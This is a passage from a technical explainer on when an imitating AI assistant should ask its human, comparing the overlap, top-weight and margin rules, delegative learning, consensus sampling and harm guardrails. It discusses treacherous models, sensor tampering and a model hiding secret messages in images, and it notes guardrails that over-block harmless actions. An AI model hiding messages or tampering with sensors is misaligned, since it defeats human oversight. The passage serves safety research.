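Ignoring constants, with 100 steps and a permitted shortfall of one unit of reward, that is about 1,400 labels compared with a million.

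The saving requires that the expert's policy is among the candidates, that the VC dimension is finite, and that the region where the remaining candidates disagree shrinks fast enough as they approach the truth. If asking selectively doesn't help in the individual rounds, RAIL can need T times as many labels as passive learning. Judah and colleagues leave open whether any active imitator can match passive learning in the worst case and still achieve the exponential saving in the best case.

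The same saving is possible without a small committee. One learner that achieves it, which Judah and colleagues take from earlier work by Cohn and others, asks whenever any two models that fit all previous answers disagree about the current input. For deterministic models, this is the overlap rule with every surviving model in the top set. The result does depend on having a simulator, where the learner can depart from the expert any number of times without penalty, and Cohen and colleagues' imitator has no simulator.

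### Teachers who differ from one another

*Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) describes two teachers who prefer different but equally good actions in the same situation. A learner that imitates both of them well will choose between the actions at random. If it asks whenever its own choice is uncertain, it will keep asking forever.

The paper separates three sources of uncertainty: each teacher may act at random, the teachers may differ from one another, and the learner may not yet know how they behave. Only the last shrinks with more answers. It is the mutual information between the learner's parameters and its action, the quantity used in BALD. If the environment picks a teacher at random for each question, the learner in effect faces one random demonstrator, and the differences between teachers are no reason to ask.

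In practice, the learner has to estimate that quantity by sampling settings of its own parameters and then a few teachers for each setting. Suppose that Ruth and her husband are equally likely to answer on any evening, that she always picks the Harbour and he always picks the Mill, and that ten networks have all learned this perfectly. The true mutual information is zero. But if each network's prediction is estimated from five sampled teachers, one network may draw Ruth four times and another only twice, so their predictions will seem to disagree. By this section's arithmetic, the estimate comes to about 0.15 bits, more than ten times the true mutual information in the three-model example, where one model holding 1 percent of the weight dissents. Sampling fifty teachers per network reduces the error to about 0.01 bits, which is still as large as the true value in that example.

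This effect appeared in experiments where a learner moved across a small grid while copying two different deterministic teachers. With few samples, its estimated ignorance rose during training even though it was learning. With 50 samples, the estimate began to fall, as it should.

The paper's own algorithm avoids the problem by asking when the learner predicts that it will make too little progress towards its goal. In a harder test, the learner followed written directions through photographed buildings. The experimenters tuned every method to ask about equally often with one deterministic teacher, then changed the teachers but kept the thresholds fixed.

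| Reason to ask | One deterministic teacher | One random teacher | Two different deterministic teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness within each learned teacher | 30.5% of steps | 38.9% | 32.4% |
| Total uncertainty about the action | 27.1% | 39.0% | 34.5% |
| Too little predicted progress | 27.8% | 29.6% | 29.6% |

The progress rule also reached the goal at least about as often as the others, in roughly 35 percent of attempts. But it requires the teacher to report the distance to the goal with each answer, and many tasks have no such number. An imitator meant to match a demonstrator's choices, whatever their purpose, cannot use it. No learner in the experiments used a well-estimated mutual information to decide when to ask, so the results are evidence against thresholds on total uncertainty and careless estimates of ignorance, but not against BALD itself.

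### A dissenter with 1 percent of the weight

A sampled committee will usually miss a model that disagrees with the others but has little posterior weight. In the three-model example, Model 3 has 1 percent of the weight and predicts that Ruth will avoid the Harbour. A committee of two models drawn from the posterior includes Model 3 only 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2 percent of the time, whereas the overlap rule, with α at 0.005, asks 59 percent of the time.

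Suppose that Model 3 is right and that every evening is like this one. The assistant draws a new committee of two each evening and asks if their predictions differ. It waits about 50 evenings before its first question. If Ruth answers with the Mill each time, as Model 3 predicts she almost always will, Model 3 needs six answers to gain more than half the weight. The waits between questions get shorter, and the six answers take about 89 evenings in total. In the meantime the assistant books the Harbour about 50 times, though Ruth would go there once in a hundred evenings. The overlap rule collects the same six answers in about 10 evenings, with only about a 10 percent chance of booking the Harbour even once without asking.

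If Model 1 is right instead, which is far more likely by the assistant's own weights, the overlap rule asks few extra questions here. A single answer of "the Harbour" is usually enough to push Model 3 out of the top set, and Ruth gives one after fewer than two questions on average. The committee saves many more questions when there are many dissenting models with little weight. With fifty of them, each holding 1 percent of the weight and disagreeing about a different kind of evening, the overlap rule would need about 80 questions to deal with them all, while the committee would ask on about one evening in fifty.

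A larger committee narrows the gap, but slowly:

| Committee size | Chance of including a model with weight 0.01 | Chance of including a model with weight 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 459 | 99% | 4.5% |

The committee would need about 46,000 members to have a 99 percent chance of including a model with a weight of one in ten thousand. A committee that large would take a lot of computation, and it would ask about nearly everything that the overlap rule asks about.

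In the restaurant example, the imitator samples a new committee every evening, so it has many chances to draw the dissenting model. A rare and irreversible decision offers only one chance. If models with 0.1 percent of the weight predict that Ruth would refuse the fraudulent invoice, an imitator with a committee of two has about a 0.2 percent chance of asking her. If it doesn't ask, it almost certainly pays the invoice.

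## Asking until one model holds most of the weight

The top-weight rule decides when to ask using only the posterior weight m of the most likely model, or *leader*. It doesn't use the models' predictions, unlike a sampled committee, which can miss a disagreeing model with little weight but does respond to the decision at hand. In the *threshold form*, the imitator asks at every step while m is below 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is a small number, and then follows the leader. In the *proportional form*, it asks with probability 1 − m at each step and otherwise follows the leader.

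In the example with three models of Ruth, the leading model has a weight of 0.90. With δ at 0.05, the threshold form would ask her every evening. The proportional form would ask on one evening in ten, whether or not the models agree about that evening.

Cohen and colleagues survey imitators that ask, and none of those they describe uses this rule. Those imitators monitor predicted error, the value at risk or the disagreement within an ensemble. The top-weight rule is mainly useful as a baseline, but its threshold form has a solid justification in a neighboring field.

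### A stopping rule from statistics

In the sequential tests that Abraham Wald pioneered, a statistician collects observations one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Wald fixed the kind of observation in advance. In 1959 Herman Chernoff let the statistician choose each experiment based on earlier results, as *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) explains.

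Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) give the threshold explicitly in their Bayesian version, *Active sequential hypothesis testing*. Each observation adds a loss of one unit, and a wrong final verdict adds a loss of L. A tester who stops now and names the leader loses L(1 − m) on average. Once m reaches 1 − 1/L, this is at most one unit, the loss from a single further observation, so the tester should stop. They use this threshold in two testing procedures, and for one of them they prove that the ratio of its loss to the lowest possible loss approaches 1 as L grows. In the threshold form, δ is 1/L, so if the loss from a mistake is a hundred times the loss from a question, δ should be 0.01.

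In this setting, a small δ requires few extra questions. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025) prove in *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that if the average chance of error must stay below δ and each kind of observation has a fixed cost, the lowest achievable total cost grows in proportion to log(1/δ). Suppose the assistant gives equal weight to two models of Ruth. In one she always goes to the Harbour, and in the other she tosses a fair coin to decide. If she always goes to the Harbour, each answer doubles the odds in favor of the correct model. Seven answers take its weight above 0.99, and 14 take it above 0.9999.

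Unlike the tester, who gives a single verdict, an imitator keeps acting and can be wrong more than once. It also can't choose the experiment that best separates the leading model from its rivals, because it can ask only about the situation it is in. Naghshvar and Javidi also assume that some available experiment can distinguish any two hypotheses. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates Chernoff's own version, in which the possible states of the world fall into two groups and the tester has to decide only which group contains the true state. States within one group may therefore remain indistinguishable. The top-weight rule requires a single model to hold most of the weight, so models that the imitator can't tell apart may keep the rule from being satisfied.

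### What a high top weight guarantees

Once the leader's weight is high, the mixture can differ from it only slightly. Let P₁ be the leader's prediction and Q the weighted average of all the other models' predictions. The mixture is then P̄ = mP₁ + (1 − m)Q, so

TV(P̄, P₁) = (1 − m) × TV(Q, P₁) ≤ 1 − m

When the threshold form stops asking, the distance between the leader and the mixture is at most δ in every situation, including ones the assistant has never encountered. For a single step, it therefore hardly matters which of the two the imitator follows. The actual distance is often much smaller. For Ruth's three models, 1 − m is 0.10, but the distance between Model 1 and the mixture is 0.0059.

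A false leader is also unlikely to reach the threshold. If any false model holds a weight of 1 − δ, the true model holds at most δ. The supermartingale argument behind the overlap rule's second guarantee applies here too, with δ in place of α. If w is the true model's prior weight, the chance that its weight ever falls as low as δ is at most

δ/w

This limit covers all the false models together, however many there are. If Ruth tosses a fair coin in the two-model example and δ is 0.01, the limit is 2 percent. The true chance of settling on the false model is lower, 1 in 128, because it happens only if she picks the Harbour seven times in a row. In the travel agency, where w is 1/531,441, using this limit to keep the chance below 1 percent would require a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

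*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) shows that the chance of a particular false model ever outweighing the true one is at most the false model's prior weight divided by the true model's. A false model that starts with a hundredth of the true model's weight therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever overtaking it.

### Models that split the weight

Suppose the assistant has two models of Ruth that start with equal weight and always make the same predictions. Every answer multiplies both weights by the same number, so neither model can hold more than half of the total. With any δ below one half, the threshold form asks Ruth about every dinner forever, and the proportional form asks on at least half of all evenings. The assistant can't learn from her answers which model is right, and it doesn't need to know, because both predict the same thing.

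Copies like these are unavoidable if the models include every program that computes a policy, because anyone can pad a program with steps that do nothing. If the heaviest program for Ruth's policy holds 60 percent of the combined weight of all the programs for that policy, m can never settle above 0.6. Merging the copies would solve this, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way.

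Merging also doesn't help with models that are nearly the same. If one model gives the Harbour a probability of 0.600 and another gives it 0.601, the assistant would need about 2.2 million answers to reach odds of 99 to 1 between them, and would learn at most whether Ruth goes to the Harbour on one extra evening in a thousand.

In an example by Poland and Hutter, a false model can stay in the lead even as its predictions become almost perfect. Suppose Ruth always goes to the Harbour, and the model that predicts this starts with a weight of 1/8. Its rival gives the Mill a probability of 1/2 on the first evening, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. By the twentieth evening, the two models' probabilities differ by less than one in a million. But the rival loses only a limited amount of weight for its early mistakes, and its share never falls below about 67 percent. With δ at 0.01,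 an imitator using the threshold form would never stop asking.

Robots that help their users steer them show a similar weakness in practice. Many of these systems infer the user's goal from the user's movements and help only once a single goal is probable enough. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tested such a system with people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm holding a fork to a bite of food. It helped only 31 percent of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach its confidence threshold.

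All the bites were on the same plate, so turning the fork the right way and moving it towards the plate would have helped with any of them. Javdani and colleagues' own system does this by choosing the movement with the lowest expected remaining cost over all the goals. Users reached their bites faster with it, used the joystick less, and said the early help was the most useful. The robot could tell what to do next without being certain of the goal. The top-weight rule treats uncertainty about the model as if it were always uncertainty about the action.

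### After the last question

Under the threshold form, once the assistant stops asking, it never starts again, because the rule depends only on the weights and the weights change only when Ruth answers. If Ruth chooses by tossing a coin and happens to pick the Harbour seven times in a row, the assistant books the Harbour every evening from then on, though an eighth question would have had a 50% chance of exposing the mistake.

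The rule also makes the assistant ask at the wrong moments, because it ignores the situation. The two earlier models both predict a coin toss on ordinary evenings but disagree about Ruth's wedding anniversary. If they have equal weight, the assistant using the threshold form asks on every ordinary evening until the anniversary, up to 364 times, and the answers don't help it tell the models apart. If the model that predicts the Harbour has a weight of 0.99 and δ is 0.01, the assistant never asks, even on the anniversary, so it will book the wrong restaurant every year if the other model is right.

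The proportional form still asks on one evening in a hundred, but it is no more likely to ask on the anniversary than on any other evening. It would ask Ruth three or four pointless questions a year and take about a hundred years, on average, to ask one on the anniversary. The overlap rule with α at 0.005 would ask on the first anniversary and on no ordinary evening.

A designer could make the threshold form safer by lowering δ to α. Once the leader holds more than 1 − α of the weight, every other model fails the test for the top set, so the overlap rule also stops asking. The threshold form with δ = α therefore never stops before the overlap rule does, and it gives the same limit on the chance of losing the true model. However, it asks extra questions, because it asks at every step until it stops.

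In the travel agency example, Cohen and colleagues' imitator asked approximately 487 questions with α at 10⁻¹⁴. Some of the agent's probabilities take about 141 answers to settle at that level, and two of the three clients need a recommendation at only one step in 16. With δ at 10⁻¹⁴, the threshold form would therefore have to ask at roughly 16 × 141 ≈ 2,300 steps in a row before it could stop. About 1,400 of those questions would be pointless, because no client needs a recommendation at those steps.

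### When every model is wrong

A model's posterior weight is relative to the other models, so a model can hold nearly all the weight without being accurate. Suppose Ruth goes to the Harbour on dry evenings and to the Mill on wet ones, and half of all evenings are wet. The assistant has two models that don't account for the weather. One gives the Harbour a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3.

The two models are equally wrong. Each Harbour answer multiplies the odds in favor of the first model by 7/3, and each Mill answer divides them by 7/3, so the odds follow a random walk with no tendency in either direction. With δ at 0.01, the assistant stops asking when one restaurant is six answers ahead, which takes 36 answers on average. One model then has a weight of 0.994, and which one it is depends on chance. From then on, the assistant books Ruth's restaurant by a weighted random draw, regardless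 of the weather.

The limit of δ/w gives no protection here, because the true model has no prior weight. The overlap rule would also fail. With α at 0.005, it would stop asking once one restaurant was seven answers ahead. Cohen and colleagues say that one of the main weaknesses of their results is that the set of models must include the true one. Poland and Hutter note that this condition is generally essential for both the mixture and the single most likely model, though good predictions are still possible if some model is close enough to the truth in a suitable sense. The threshold form is the most misleading of these rules here, since a designer could easily read m = 0.994 as a 99.4 percent chance that the assistant is right about Ruth.

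### What it costs to follow a single model

The proportional form sometimes lets the imitator follow a leader that is far from certain. Poland and Hutter compare predictions from the leader alone with predictions from the mixture, for a learner that sees every answer. At each step, they sum the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the possible answers. Over all time, the expected total is at most ln(1/w) for the mixture and at most 21/w for the leader.

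| Models with equal prior weight | Limit for the mixture | Limit for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 21,000 |
| 531,441 (the travel agency) | 13.2 | 11.2 million |

The limit for the mixture holds because the mixture gives any sequence of answers at least w times the probability that the true model gives it. The KL divergence from the true model to the mixture, added up over all steps, is therefore at most ln(1/w). The squared gaps at each step are never larger than the divergence at that step, so their total has the same limit.

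This argument fails for the leader, because the lead can pass from one false model to the next. Poland and Hutter construct a case in which this happens at nearly every step. In terms of Ruth's bills, suppose she pays every bill, and the assistant starts with 1,000 equally weighted models. One of them is true. Each of the other 999 predicts that she will start refusing at a different bill, from the first to the 999th, and refuse every bill after that. Each of her first 999 payments eliminates one false model and leaves the rest tied. If ties always go to the model that predicts she will refuse the next bill, the leader is wrong about all of the first 999 bills.

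The mixture does far better on the same bills. At the first bill only one model in 1,000 predicts a refusal, so the mixture gives a refusal probability 0.001. This probability rises as models are eliminated, reaching one half at the 999th bill. An assistant that sampled its predictions from the mixture would make about 6.5 mistakes in total. When the mixture gives a wrong prediction high probability, the models behind that prediction hold much of the weight, and Ruth's answer eliminates them all at once. When the leader is wrong, her answer may eliminate only the leader, and as many as 1/w models can start with at least as much weight as the true one.

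An imitator that asks can replace the leader's errors with questions, but the number of questions can still grow in proportion to 1/w. No model holds more than half the weight until the last false one is ruled out, so the threshold form asks about all 999 bills. With α at 0.001 or less, the overlap rule also asks about all of them, because one dissenting model is enough to trigger a question. Cohen and colleagues note that their bound on questions, in which w appears as 24/w, resembles the bound for the leader more than the one for the mixture.

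The leader's total error can also grow with 1/w in a milder way. Poland and Hutter consider a fair coin and a set of N coins with smaller and smaller biases, all given equal weight. If the fair coin is the true one, the leader's total error is at least (N − 4)/84. But the error after n tosses shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the total becomes large only because this decline continues for exponentially many tosses. They consider this tolerable in practice, unlike the case where large errors persist. In *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (2006), they prove that for certain important sets of coin models, the limit on the leader's total error is about as small as the mixture's.

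In the comments under his post, michaelcohen called a case like the bills "pretty preposterous" in the real world. He argued that if the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the false models that started with more weight than the true one would fail to predict it. As long as each answer eliminates a large share of these models, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. He was not convinced that this phase ever ends, but thought that if it did, the remaining rivals would be treacherous models that each first err at a different time.

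## Asking only when the dissenting models weigh enough

If each wrong model errs on a different occasion, an imitator that asks whenever any model dissents may need one question for every wrong model. It can ask far fewer questions if it ignores dissent from models with little combined weight. To do that safely, its designers need more information, such as how much weight the harmful models could hold.

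### A lead that harmful models could not create

In the comments under michaelcohen's post, Paul Christiano described a case in which ignoring dissent seems impossible. N models of a deterministic human start with equal weight, and only one is right. All the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action on one of N decisions, but the imitator can't identify that decision in advance. On each of the other decisions, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. One model therefore disagrees with all the others on every decision, and the imitator can't tell whether the dissenter is right, so Christiano concluded that it has to ask about all N decisions.

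Vanessa Kosoy replied with a sketch of the margin rule, which excludes this case by assumption. Kosoy assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ, so the imitator discards lighter models at the start. Kosoy also assumes that harmful models have a total prior weight of at most ε, whereas in Christiano's example they have nearly all the prior weight. The sketch covers two possible actions and deterministic models. For each action, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the models that predict it and that no answer has yet contradicted. It takes an action if that action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε or if no remaining model predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks.

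As michaelcohen explained, harmful models can shift the lead by at most ε. If the lead is larger than ε, the imitator does what it would have done without them. If one side has no models, the true model must be on the other, because a correct model of a deterministic human is never contradicted.

Suppose that ε is 0.05 and the assistant has to decide whether to pay one of Ruth's bills:

| Weight of models predicting that she pays | Weight of models predicting that she refuses | What the assistant does |
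|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | Pays |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | Asks |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | Asks |
| 0.03 | 0 | Pays |

The assistant pays when 40 percent of the weight dissents but asks when only a quarter of the remaining weight does, because the rule does not rescale the weights as models drop out. In the third row, only 0.04 of the weight is left, and harmful models could account for all of it. Once the surviving models together weigh no more than ε, the imitator asks about any dissent, just as the overlap rule would if its top set contained all of them.

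Kosoy's count of the questions has two stages:

1. The imitator asks only when the two sides are within ε of each other, and each answer eliminates one side. While the survivors weigh much more than ε, each question therefore removes about half of their weight. After about log₂(1/ε) questions, they weigh about ε.
2. Each survivor weighs at least δ, so about ε/δ of them are left at most. Every further question eliminates at least one.

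The total number of questions is of order log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.001, this is 4.3 + 50, or about 54 questions, and including the constants gives at most 59. An imitator that asks whenever any model dissents could need nearly 1/δ = 1,000 questions.

Kosoy thought extending the rule to random humans would be mostly a technical matter. michaelcohen was less sure it would be easy, since probabilities that tend to zero can still have an infinite sum. Christiano accepted the deterministic result and expected about ε²/δ² questions in the random case, where harmful models can shift probabilities slightly without making a flagrant error. That would be 2,500 questions in the example, ignoring constants. He gave no derivation, but a square is plausible because the number of answers needed to tell two probabilities apart grows with the inverse square of their difference. The deterministic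 and random counts both depend on ε/δ, which Christiano thought might be astronomically large.

The rule asks fewer questions because it ignores models that are wrong but not harmful. In the case of the fraudulent invoice, models with 99.9 percent of the weight predict that Ruth would pay, so the assistant pays without asking. If she would have spotted the fraud, those models are wrong and the money is lost, but most of them are not harmful in Kosoy's sense, since harmful models have at most 5 percent of the weight. Kosoy also excludes this case, by assuming that an imitator with no harmful models is safe. She found the assumption plausible but wanted a formal justification. As noted in another comment in the thread, a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless model.

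Kosoy also assumed that asking never makes safe behavior unsafe, but said this assumption should be questioned. Christiano worried that many well-behaved systems might all stop to ask at the same moment. In response, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that works out how to organise the world, rather than with trillions of robots.

### An adviser who never enters a trap

Two years before the forum discussion, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studied a related problem that replaces the limit on harmful models with an assumption about the human. A learner pursues reward in a world with *traps*, states that permanently reduce the reward it can get. At each step the learner either acts or delegates to an adviser, whose action then takes effect. It has N hypotheses, each of which combines a model of the world with a model of the adviser.

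The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state must have a probability greater than some number c of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. An adviser who meets both conditions can still be quite poor. If the world has no traps, someone who acts at random can qualify, so a learner that always delegated could do badly.

The learner works as follows:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
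2. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action. If so, it delegates.
3. After each step, it updates the weights using everything it has observed, and discards every hypothesis whose weight is below a threshold η.

As long as the true hypothesis remains, the learner takes only actions that the adviser might have taken, however rarely, and none of these leads into a trap. Suppose every hypothesis implies that Ruth goes to the Mill one evening in a hundred. An assistant using the overlap rule would book the Mill that often, but a delegative learner could book it every evening if it expected more reward there. The method therefore prevents irreversible harm but does not make the learner imitate the adviser.

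This test is closer to the overlap rule than to the margin rule, because one remaining hypothesis is enough to make the learner delegate. The tolerance comes from η, which lets the learner take calculated risks by ignoring very unlikely hypotheses. The chance that it ever discards the truth is at most η(N − 1). Until then, the expected number of delegations is of order

ln N / (ηc)

When the learner delegates, some hypotheses with a weight of at least η imply that the adviser takes the proposed action with a probability of more than c, while others with a weight of at least η imply that the adviser never takes it. Seeing the adviser's choice therefore gives the learner information of order ηc on average. Since the learner's initial uncertainty is only ln N, it delegates at most about ln N/(ηc) times, before constants. With ten hypotheses, an η of 0.001 and a c of 0.1, that is about 23,000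 times, and the learner loses the true hypothesis with a probability of at most 0.9 percent. Because η has to be well below 1/N, the bound on delegations grows faster than N.

The bound grows slowly with the length of the task, however. If the learner plans over a period 10,000 times as long, the bound on delegations grows tenfold, compared with about 460-fold for the overlap rule, and the bound on the average reward lost per step falls tenfold. But Kosoy's result covers only finite lists of hypotheses, states and actions, and the learner has to choose its settings in advance for the period it plans over. Cohen and colleagues' imitator has infinitely many models and runs indefinitely with the same α.

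Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the reward at each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe then, and try to maximize the product of these chances. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are recoverable, the learner's rate of asking and how far it falls short of the mentor can both go to zero as the time horizon grows.

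### Agreement among models that nobody trusts

A different approach counts models instead of weighing them. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with k AI models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. They worry about harm that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. Their algorithm runs for up to R rounds:

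1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a candidate output from it.
2. Find the probability that each model gives this candidate. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, the algorithm abstains, which for an imitator would mean asking the human.

In each round, the chance of returning a given output is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. The sum of these averages over all outputs is Z, the chance that a round succeeds, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. If s and R are both 1, Z is the overlap of the k models, and the algorithm is the same as the overlap rule with those models as the top set.

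For any set of harmful outputs, the probability that consensus sampling returns one is at most the number of rounds, R, times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds even if nobody can define which outputs are harmful. Suppose three models must decide whether to pay the fraudulent invoice. Two give paying a probability of 0.001, and the third, which is harmful, gives it a probability of 1. Following a model picked at random would mean paying about a third of the time. With s at 2 and four rounds, consensus sampling pays with a probability of 0.0019, below the limit of 0.004, and abstains 6 percent of the time. If two of the three models were harmful, the average of the two lowest probabilities would be about 0.5, so the limit would be above 1 and give no protection.

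If every model is deterministic, consensus sampling can choose an action only if it has more than k − s votes, so the harmful models can't get an action through by themselves. When 100 models, of which five may be harmful, split 60–40 between two actions, the margin rule always takes the majority action. One round of consensus sampling takes the majority action 58 percent of the time and the minority action 37 percent of the time, and abstains 5 percent of the time. It limits the influence of harmful models, but it isn't designed to find the most likely answer.

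The limit on risk needs no further assumptions, but a limit on abstention does. Kalai and colleagues prove one for cases where a majority of the models are safe and their predictions overlap. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is at least 0.2, the algorithm abstains with a probability of at most 0.9^R, where R is the number of rounds. With 20 rounds, this limit is about 12 percent, and the limit on risk is 20 times the safe models' average risk.

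Their limits also apply to each request separately, so when an imitator takes many steps, the limit on the probability of harm could grow by a factor of R at each one. With R at 2, the limit for a harmful sequence of ten actions would be about a thousand times higher than with R at 1. Under the overlap rule, the factor at each step shrinks towards one as the models come to agree.

In one experiment, Kalai and colleagues used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B as three sources, two ordinary and one that hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. They ran the algorithm on 30 prompts with s = 2. It never returned an image with a hidden number, and it abstained on 37 percent of prompts with one round, 23 percent with two, 10 percent with three and none with four. The formula gives 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 percent, and the differences are consistent with so small a sample. Each round had only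 an even chance of returning an image, even though the two safe sources were identical, because the harmful source gave their images zero probability, which always counted as one of the two lowest. The harmful images were easy to reject because the harmful source put all its probability on a single image.

With 30 prompts, the true rate of harmful images could still be as high as 12 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check.

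Two safe language models may overlap very little on long answers, because there are so many ways to write the same thing. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap when there are few possible answers, as in a yes-or-no decision. Low overlap should therefore be less of a problem for an imitator that chooses from a short list of actions than for a chatbot.

Weighing dissent also requires the models' full probabilities. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) compares two ways of combining reference language models, and found that taking the lowest probability outright led to far more abstention than taking a minimum relative to a base model. On one of the two systems tested, abstention happened where the reference models had no possible next word in common. The provider's software had already removed unlikely words, so a word with a low probability under one model may have appeared to have zero probability.

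*Reliable Consensus Sampling*, an algorithm from *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), abstains less often by flipping a coin after the last failed round to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected candidates. This halves the abstentions, but in the invoice example, with a single round, it would pay the fraudster about 17 percent of the time. That may be acceptable for a system that can otherwise only give no answer, but an imitator can ask the human.

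### Weighing a model's plausibility against the harm it predicts

All of these rules ignore the stakes, so they treat a disagreement over two restaurants the same as one over fraud. The guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* takes the stakes into account. Its models are theories of the world, and each predicts the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail estimates the risk from these predictions and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

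Suppose theory A has a posterior weight of 0.999 and gives a 0.05 percent chance that paying an invoice will do harm. Theory B has a weight of 0.001 and predicts that harm is certain. Each theory had a prior weight of 0.5. The paper's bounds and a simple average give very different estimates:

| Estimate | Risk of paying |
|---|---|
| Average over the theories, by weight | 0.0015 |
| Harm predicted by the theory with the highest product of weight and harm | 1 |
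| That highest product, divided by 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Worst harm predicted in the top set, α = 0.0005 | 1 |
| Worst harm predicted in the top set, α = 0.04 | 0.0005 |

The second estimate follows theory B because 0.001 × 1 is larger than 0.999 × 0.0005. If the risk under theory A were 0.2 percent instead of 0.05 percent, theory A's product would be the larger one, and the estimate would fall from 1 to 0.002 even though theory B hadn't changed. The paper proves that this estimate eventually stops understating the true risk if the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but it gives no general figure for how much data that takes. An agent whose actions change its situation doesn't produce data of this kind.

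The third estimate drops the requirement of independent data. It relies on the supermartingale argument behind the overlap rule's second guarantee, which shows that the true theory's weight has at least a 90 percent chance of never falling below 0.05, a tenth of its prior weight. The true theory's weight times the harm it predicts can't exceed the highest such product among all the theories. So if its weight is at least 0.05, the true risk can't exceed the highest product divided by 0.05. If the true theory's prior weight is small, the divisor is also small, and the bound can be far above 1, which makes it useless.

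The last two estimates take the worst prediction in the overlap rule's top set. Both values of α are below 0.05, so by the same guarantee both bounds hold with at least 90 percent probability. The paper calls this result much stronger than the third, but notes that the top set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

A guardrail of this kind would let the assistant book either restaurant without asking, since no theory predicts harm from either booking. But the designers need data about harm, which a model of Ruth's choices does not contain. The paper leaves the process for generating such data to future work.

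The paper tested the guardrails in a game with ten actions and up to 25 steps. The agent didn't know which of 1,024 possible reward rules was true, and it died if a single reward exceeded a set limit, so the actions with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. When α was close to zero, the top-set guardrail blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to one, the guardrail blocked very little, and the agent died often. In between, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The true rule had a prior weight of about 0.001, so the guarantee applies only for α below that, where the guardrail is most cautious. The risk threshold also matters, because a 10 percent risk of death seems tolerable once but is fatal 93 percent of the time when taken 25 times in a row.

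The main open problem is excessive caution. A simple theory may predict that a harmless action is harmful, and the existing data may not refute it. In that case, a guardrail that can only block actions will keep blocking that one. The paper suggests having a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior, as the demonstrator already does for an imitator that asks.

The top set does help with another problem. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the system's sensors record harm. The two agree until someone first tampers with the sensors, just as a treacherous model agrees with the true one until a certain moment. If α is low enough, both theories are very likely to stay in the top set until then. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

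### What has to be known to save questions

In the example used for the top-weight rule, Ruth pays every bill, but 999 of 1,000 equally weighted models each wrongly predict a refusal at a different bill.

| Rule | Questions over 999 bills | What the designers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap rule, α at or below 0.001 | 999 | A lower limit on the true model's prior weight |
| Delegative learner, η below 0.001 | 999 | A finite list containing the truth, and that the adviser avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally |
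| Margin rule, ε = 0.05 | 0 | The same lower limit, and an upper limit on the weight of harmful models |
| Consensus sampling, s = 950, one round | About 1 | How many of the models are safe |
| Harm guardrail, top-set version | Only when a model in the top set predicts harm | A lower limit on the true model's prior weight, and how to predict harm |

The margin rule and consensus sampling avoid nearly all the questions because 999 models outweigh one at every bill. They would avoid the same questions even if the one dissenting model were right.

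Designers who are unsure of their assumptions can raise ε or lower s. With ε at 1, no lead is large enough, so an imitator using the margin rule asks whenever the surviving models disagree, as it would under the overlap rule. Setting s to 1 has the same effect in a single round of consensus sampling.

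## How many questions safety requires

When designers cannot limit the weight of harmful models, an imitator may need to ask nearly as many questions as it has models. Paul Christiano argued this in the comments under michaelcohen's post, using the example that Kosoy's margin rule excludes by assumption. He concluded that the number of questions is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true model, unless the designers can use some other feature of the models. He guessed that this weight is below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, so the imitator might have to ask an unacceptable number of questions.

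### One fatal decision among many

In Christiano's example, one of N equally weighted models is true. All the false models agree on a catastrophic action at one of N decisions, and at each of the other decisions a single false model errs. The table shows the example for N = 4, with the catastrophic decision third.

| Decision | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
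| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Fatal | Fatal | Fatal | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

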